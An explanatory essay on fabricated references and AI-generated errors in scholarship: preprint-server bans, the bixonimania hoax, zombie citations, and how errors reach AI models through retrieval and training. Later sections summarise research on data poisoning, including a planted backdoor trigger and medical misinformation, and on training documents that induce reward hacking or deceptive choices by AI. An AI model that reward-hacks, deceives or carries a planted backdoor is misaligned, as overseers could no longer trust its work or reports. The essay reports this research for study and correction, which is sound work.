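arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints, and it hears appeals. Even supporters doubt that this is enough. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale. Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI help for peer review, told Nature that banned researchers will simply publish elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host their work.

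Bans work best if a few people cause most of the trouble, which seems to be true of low-quality papers in general. Dietterich says a relatively small proportion of authors take up much of the moderators' time, and the psychologist Brian Nosek told Nature that he had informal evidence of the same pattern. Fabricated citations are less concentrated. Zhao and colleagues found them spread thinly across many papers, so banning a few prolific offenders would not prevent most of them unless the threat of a ban also made everyone else check their citations.

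arXiv has published no rate of fabricated citations since the ban began. Submissions have kept growing, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). In October arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 new papers that month. One month is too short to judge the cap, and the number of papers says nothing about how many contain errors. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues for August 2025, 0.39% of arXiv references, could serve as a baseline for the ban. If the rate fell on arXiv but not on bioRxiv, the ban would be a plausible cause.

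Nobody has settled the penalty for one false reference either. The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) discusses whether the NeurIPS papers should be retracted or corrected, and what a bad reference reveals about the rest of a paper. Dietterich thinks authors who don't check simple things probably don't check harder ones. This is plausible, but it remains a guess until someone compares the results and methods of papers with and without fabricated citations.

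### Showing the evidence

Wikipedia's general rule on sources requires anyone who adds or restores a statement to cite a reliable source that directly supports it. Other editors may remove the statement if that person doesn't. The rule long predates ChatGPT, but it also means that an editor who pastes in LLM text can't demand that volunteers disprove it. Since August 2025, administrators have also been able to delete a page quickly if it shows clear signs of unreviewed LLM output, such as references to works that don't exist. In March 2026, the English Wikipedia barred editors from using LLMs to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for basic copy-editing and translation.

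LessWrong, which along with the Effective Altruism Forum hosts much of the commentary on AI risk, has asked for less. Its March 2025 policy told writers who used AI to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. That minimum is enough time to read a post several times and edit it, but not to check it. At that rate, a writer would have eight minutes to verify the 129 items in the 400-word practice article in Borel's guide, or less than four seconds per item. Readers also can't see whether the writer verified anything, whereas on Wikipedia they can at least look for the citation.

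The NeurIPS position-paper track required authors who had to defend their papers to provide a version history with a draft from before the AI edits, one from just after the main edits, and the final text. They had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs expect such records to become normal. A writer who keeps a log and earlier drafts could easily provide this history, but it would show only who wrote the claims and not whether they are true.

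Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these rules reduces errors. Only one of the five demands, showing a supporting passage for each claim, directly addresses unsupported citations. It also requires the most work from authors, which may be why no major AI conference has adopted it.

### Book publishers after the Rosenbaum case

Publishers rarely make their contracts public, and none appears to have announced new terms in response to *The Future of Truth*, so there is no evidence on whether any AI clause in a book contract prevents errors. The headline of Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) includes the phrase "nobody knows what to do about it".

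The same article describes a case that shows how hard such a clause would be to apply. In March 2026 Hachette withdrew a forthcoming horror novel after people online accused its author of using AI. The author denied it and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book. If that is true, the author could have signed in good faith a promise not to use AI and still broken it.

A promise that the facts are accurate avoids this problem, because it applies no matter who used which tool. But it mostly determines who pays for errors afterwards. Rosenbaum paid for his correction only after the false quotations were in print. Holding back part of the advance until someone has checked the sources would at least get the checking done before publication, but no publisher is known to have tried it.

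### Outsiders and small teams

Strict rules can be harder on people without institutional support. An academic email address used to be enough for a new author to submit to arXiv, but since January 2026 new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author. A policy analyst or teacher writing about AI may not know anyone who can endorse them. Banned authors may have to pass peer review, which is easier with help from experienced colleagues.

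Penalties for false references will also fall more often on small and early-career teams, where Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of false references. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, but it lets a collaboration of thousands identify and punish the person at fault. There are practical reasons for this exception, which isn't available to small teams.

Another arXiv rule particularly affects writing on AI policy. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that hadn't passed peer review, citing low-effort LLM text as the reason. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning with two detection methods. AI text was more common in reviews, but arXiv had almost six times as many AI-generated papers of other kinds. The rule would block many legitimate papers and leave most of the AI-generated ones. The section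 on computers and society, which covers much of what an outsider with legal or social expertise might contribute, could lose half its papers.

arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and Dietterich says that good papers can wait days or weeks because of the flood. Dropping the rules would shift the cost onto them and onto careful authors, who may be outsiders too. Checking references treats people more equally than the other rules do, because whether a work exists doesn't depend on who cites it. It stays fair only if authors can run the same check before they submit and answer a flag before anyone penalises them.

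## Correcting errors before they spread to readers and training data

Some errors will get past every check before publication, and most then go uncorrected. When Topaz's team audited biomedical papers in February 2026, publishers had not corrected, retracted or added any notice to 98.4% of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Topaz says in ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026) that most people assume someone is checking.

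Some of the papers were only weeks old, and publishers may not have known about many of the references until the audit. But authors also leave false references in place when they have a clear chance to fix them, such as when a preprint is published. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Some of the references they counted may be genuine but missing from the databases, and nobody had a reason to remove those. If a third were genuine and all of those remained, about 78% of the false ones would have remained too.

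### Retract or correct

Editors disagree about what to do with an affected paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of leading medical journals, argued in a commentary on the audit that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. They wrote that authors are responsible for the whole paper and that retractions might make others check more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the right response depends on how much the results rely on the citation. Topaz agrees. He would retract a paper if the false references are central to its conclusions, but would prefer a correction for only one or two incidental ones.

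The stricter policy would also retract about 2,500 papers with only one or two false references, though many of them may report sound data. The court record gives little evidence that penalties make people check references, which weakens the argument that retractions would deter false ones. A correction is more proportionate, but it has to identify the sentence that relied on the false reference and include whatever supports that sentence now. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the reference was incidental.

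### When a false reference gets its own database record

An uncorrected false reference can become evidence that the cited work exists. Tay (2025) explains how this happens in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. A citation index collects papers, extracts their reference lists, matches each reference to a work in the index, and counts the links. When the matching fails, Google Scholar may create a record from the reference alone and label it "CITATION". The record shows a title and a citation count, but usually no abstract or link to the text, because Google Scholar doesn't have the document.

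These records have a legitimate purpose, since a real work may exist only in print. Tay's own blog posts have them. But an invented paper can get one too, probably once several papers have cited it. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references matched no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as works cited elsewhere. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

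The existence check is weaker now because a checker who searches Google Scholar for an invented title may find a record with dozens of citations. The record can also spread to library systems, which may offer to request a copy of the paper.

A checker should therefore treat a "CITATION" record as "not found", however many papers cite it. Better evidence comes from someone who has the work, such as the publisher or a library with a copy. For a journal article, the contents page of the cited issue usually settles the question, because if the reference is false, a different article will be listed for those pages. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create records from unmatched references, so a match there is stronger evidence that the work exists. Their software can still link a false reference to a real paper with a similar title, so the checker has to compare the details.

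### An article Ben Williamson never wrote

Ben Williamson studies education and technology at the University of Edinburgh and edits an academic journal. In December 2025 he was handling a submission that cited an article under his name that he had not written. The citation listed it as "Education governance and datafication," published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. He had published in that journal and written about those subjects.

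*Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) reprints the start of Williamson's account. When Williamson searched the web, he found the same title with a different year and journal, and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. He and Piattoeva have written together, but they did not write this article. Google Scholar also had a record of it, which showed 43 citations when Tay examined it.

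Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay suggests that people may have created the reference by confusing or miscopying real ones, but notes that the papers are so poor that their dates may be wrong. A paper from 2019 could not have cited either version Williamson describes, since those are dated 2021 and 2022.

Tay then asked ChatGPT to find the article. The free version said the article existed and gave a journal's web page that cited it as the source. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. This may help explain why Rao and colleagues found that systems with web search still cite works that don't exist.

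A later study, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, examined 137 papers that cited versions of the false article. According to a summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice*, it concluded that hallucinated references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. The study also checked ten AI-written essays on the same subject and classed 9.2% of their references as hallucinated. One of these exactly matched the most common version of the false article.

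The AI system might have copied that reference from a web page or learned it in training. It might also have invented it again, because the title joins two terms that Williamson often uses. Some of the 43 citations may also have been invented separately rather than copied. If so, correcting every paper that cites the article would not prevent new papers from citing it.

People were copying invented references long before LLMs. *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes one that the publisher Elsevier made up to show authors how to format a citation. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cited it. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) found the reference in 19 more journal articles from 2018 and 2019, after the first account had exposed it. Three of the 11 available in full listed it but never cited it in the text, perhaps because the authors forgot to delete the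 example from a template.

Invented references also distort who gets credit. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in them were 22.2% less likely than other cited authors to match a real researcher. Those who did match had, on average, 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable genuine references. An outsider who relies on these invented references may think a few well-known people have written even more than they have.

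The consequences can be more serious in medicine. Topaz told ThePrint that other papers already cite some of the 18 invented works from the urinary surgery paper, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how information gets into LLMs. She described it as a discolouration of the eyelids caused by blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that her team began posting about it in early 2024, with two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server.

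Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were fake. One stated that the entire paper was made up. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which made it easier for the chatbots to find. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

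Three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the disease look more credible to the chatbots. The journal retracted the paper after Nature asked about it, and the preprint server removed both preprints.

Reports of the hoax introduced new errors. aicentral describes a viral thread claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day, on any health topic. aicentral's article also says that peer reviewers at *Cureus* cited the preprints, but the paper they reviewed cited them.

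Small errors spread the same way. One news aggregator's story about the false citations in Newfoundland and Labrador's school plan wrongly placed the plan in Quebec. The provincial government's announcement, *Education Accord NL Available to the Public* (2025), gives the correct province. A reader could find that page in a minute, but someone who doesn't know Canada would have no reason to look.

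Errors of this kind often disappear without explanation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, found that WebProNews had quoted EFF's cybersecurity director, Eva Galperin, in an article about a data breach, although she had never spoken to the site. EFF reports that the article seems to be gone from WebProNews but is still in the Wayback Machine. Anyone who finds the archived copy will see the false quotation and no correction.

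### Two routes back into AI

An error can reach readers again when an AI system retrieves a page that contains it, or when a developer trains a new model on that page.

| | Retrieval | Training |
|---|---|---|
| How soon the error can appear | Within hours or days | Months later, in a new model |
| What can remove it | Correcting the page and its copies | Better data for a later model, or further training |
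| How to test for it | Ask with web search on | Ask with web search off |

AI systems that retrieve web pages can pick up an error very quickly. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described posting a false article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it. Few other pages covered the subject, so the systems had little to compare it with. Correcting the page can work almost as quickly if the system fetches the new version and no other site has copied the old one.

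Text reaches models more slowly than it reaches readers because a model's training cutoff comes months before its release. Developers often take training text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and correcting a page today doesn't change the copy that Common Crawl made last year. A model also doesn't store a claim as an entry that someone can delete, so the error may remain until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

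Osmanovic Thunström designed bixonimania to reach chatbots through their training data. But the chatbots repeated it in April 2024, at most a few months after the first posts, which is very quick for training, and Copilot could also search the web. The earliest answers therefore probably came from retrieval, though only the companies could confirm this.

### What training does with a false claim

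Repetition makes a model more likely to learn a claim. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many documents in a training corpus mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. As that number rose from about 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the model BLOOM rose from about 25% to more than 55%. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) also notes that models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs often in their training data. Tay doubts that invented references in old papers explain the ones that LLMs produce, because each occurs too rarely, but he says he has seen no direct test.

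A small share of false text in training data can affect a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in a training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models produced more harmful medical statements but did as well as clean models on standard medical tests. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, the same share would equal about 1,600 books of 70,000 words each, so by that measure one careless book about AI makes almost no difference.

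The number of documents containing an error may matter more than their share of the training data, however. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that taught models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model they tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Nothing else in the training data used the phrase, so no other text competed with the planted documents.

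An invented disease also has few other pages to compete with, while a false claim about how ChatGPT works has a huge number. The greatest risk from writing about AI is therefore probably an error about an obscure subject, such as a minor benchmark or a little-known researcher, that many sites copy from one another.

Developers filter their training data, which removes some of this repetition. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that models trained without duplicate passages reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often. But removing exact copies leaves in place a false claim that fifty writers have put in their own words.

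In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology from the corpus before training. This left their models with much less knowledge of the subject, which was hard to restore even by training them on another 300 million tokens of text. But the models could still use the information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering a corpus doesn't stop a model from using what it retrieves. False statements about AI are also much harder to recognise than documents about viruses, because a filter would need to check sources, dates and technical claims, which are the hardest parts of checking a draft.

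The best evidence on correcting errors later comes from experiments that put false facts into trained models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared several methods in *Believe It or Not*. Stating the false fact in a prompt or editing the model's internal numerical values had only shallow effects. Training the model on many AI-written documents consistent with the fact often worked much better. The model then used the fact when answering related questions and defended it when challenged, unless it contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

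If correction works the same way, one notice will do little to counter a hundred copies of an error, and developers would need many documents that state the truth. This is only an analogy, because the researchers were adding false facts, not removing ones a model had learned from the web.

### Model collapse

Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's hallucinations, citing a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In it, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

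That experiment measured the quality of the text, not whether a particular false claim passed from one model to the next. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text than when each model learned only from the previous model's output.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers add new text to the old instead of discarding everything people wrote. They compared the two cases in a simple model that fits a line to noisy data. If E is the error after the first round, then after n rounds

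error if new data replace the old = n × E

error if new data join the old ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

When the data accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total, so its noise shifts the line by about 1/n as much and adds about 1/n² as much squared error. After ten rounds, the error is 10E if the data are replaced but at most 1.55E if they accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64E, however many rounds follow. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments with language models.

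In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. They compared such models with ones trained only on real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit, so both results can hold. Models have continued to improve since 2024 while AI text has spread across the web, so the severe collapse in the Nature experiment is not a good forecast. None of these studies tested what happens to a single invented reference or wrong date in training data.

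### Whether writing about AI changes how AI behaves

Text about AI could affect a model in a way that text about most other subjects doesn't, because the model may apply it to itself. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one that always replied in German. When asked to act as that chatbot, a model could reply in German even though its training had included no examples of the chatbot doing so. This worked only when the training data described the chatbot in many different wordings.

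In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) used training documents closer to real commentary. They wrote one set claiming that Claude often exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and another claiming that it never does. Neither set showed how to exploit such flaws, but models trained on the first set became more likely to do so. Post-training similar to that used for commercial models removed the most severe behaviour.

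The main study from 2026 is *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch and varied how much of the training text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly, adding AI-written documents to increase the amount. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful or deceptive one.

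Models trained on more text about badly behaved AI chose the bad action more often. Training on extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

This is good evidence that text about AI can influence a model's behaviour, but it has limits. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones. They chose between written options, and choosing a bad option is not the same as acting badly while doing real work. The researchers also wrote the extra documents for the experiment and added them in bulk, so the results don't show the effect of one book or even a year of newspaper commentary.

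The study also varied whether the AI in the documents behaved well, not whether the documents were accurate. A correct report of a model cheating on a test would count as text about bad behaviour, while a false claim that a model is perfectly safe would count as text about good behaviour. A writer who left out true but unwelcome findings would mislead readers now to pursue an effect that nobody has shown at that scale.

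Nobody has measured how much errors in writing about AI change later models. Researchers could test this by inventing a few hundred harmless false claims about AI and adding them to a training corpus, some once and others 10, 100 or 1,000 times. They would also add corrections for half of the claims. They could then ask the trained model about each claim with web search off, and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the added text. This would show how many copies it takes for a model to learn an error, and whether corrections help.

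### What to do after publication

A writer who learns of an error can take five steps. The first three are for readers and authors who already have the false version, and they also leave fewer copies for an AI system to find.

1. Publish a dated correction at the same address as the original. It should quote the false words, give the right ones and say whether any conclusion changes. The false claim and the statement that it is false belong in the same sentence, because a retrieval system may pick up only part of the page. For an invented reference, the notice should include the full false title so that anyone who searches for it finds the notice. Williamson's post shows that this can work, since the paid version of ChatGPT sometimes found the exposure of the false article.

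2. Leave a notice if the text has to come down. After reporters found the false citations in the Newfoundland and Labrador school plan, the province removed it from its website and hired a firm to check every reference. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that officials first promised a new version within weeks, then said that it would come in the new year. Removing the file prevented new downloads but did nothing for people who already had a copy. A short list of the known errors would have helped them in the meantime.

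3. Write to those who repeated the error. The writer can find them by searching for the exact false phrase and by opening the list of citing works in Google Scholar. A public notice alone often fails to reach them. Massive Science describes a fraudulent study of omega-3 supplements that a journal had retracted 11 years earlier, and 96% of the papers that cited it did not mention the retraction. The message needs only the false words, the correction and a link to the notice. At ten minutes each, writing to the authors of all 43 papers that cited Williamson's false article would take about seven hours. Review articles and Wikipedia pages should come first, because other writers copy from them.

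4. Correct the databases. A publisher can send a corrected reference list to Crossref, which other indexes use. Google Scholar builds its "CITATION" records from the papers that cite a work, so the record for an invented article may remain until those papers change. Topaz's team wants indexes to attach a warning to affected papers, and research integrity databases to add a category for fabricated references. Anyone discussing a bad paper should link to the correction rather than cite the paper. One of Retraction Watch's readers pointed out that the Lancet letter itself cites an article with fabricated references, which gave that article its first citation.

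5. Deal with the copies. The writer can ask the Wayback Machine to save the corrected page, so that its newest copy includes the notice. The older copies should stay, because they show what the text used to say. A publisher can replace an e-book file and correct the next printing, but copies already sold will keep the error, so the notice has to stay online. Other websites that reprinted the text need a message of their own. EFF got the Arabian Post to remove a false article by contacting an editor, while a message through WebProNews's contact page went unanswered.

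A week after correcting an error, the writer can turn on web search in two or three chatbots and ask an open question about the subject, such as "What is known about bixonimania?" If a chatbot repeats the error, its links may lead to a copy that the writer missed. To check whether the error has entered training data, the writer can ask again with search off when new models come out. If a new model still gives the false version, the writer can report it to the developer, but correcting the web page again won't change that model.
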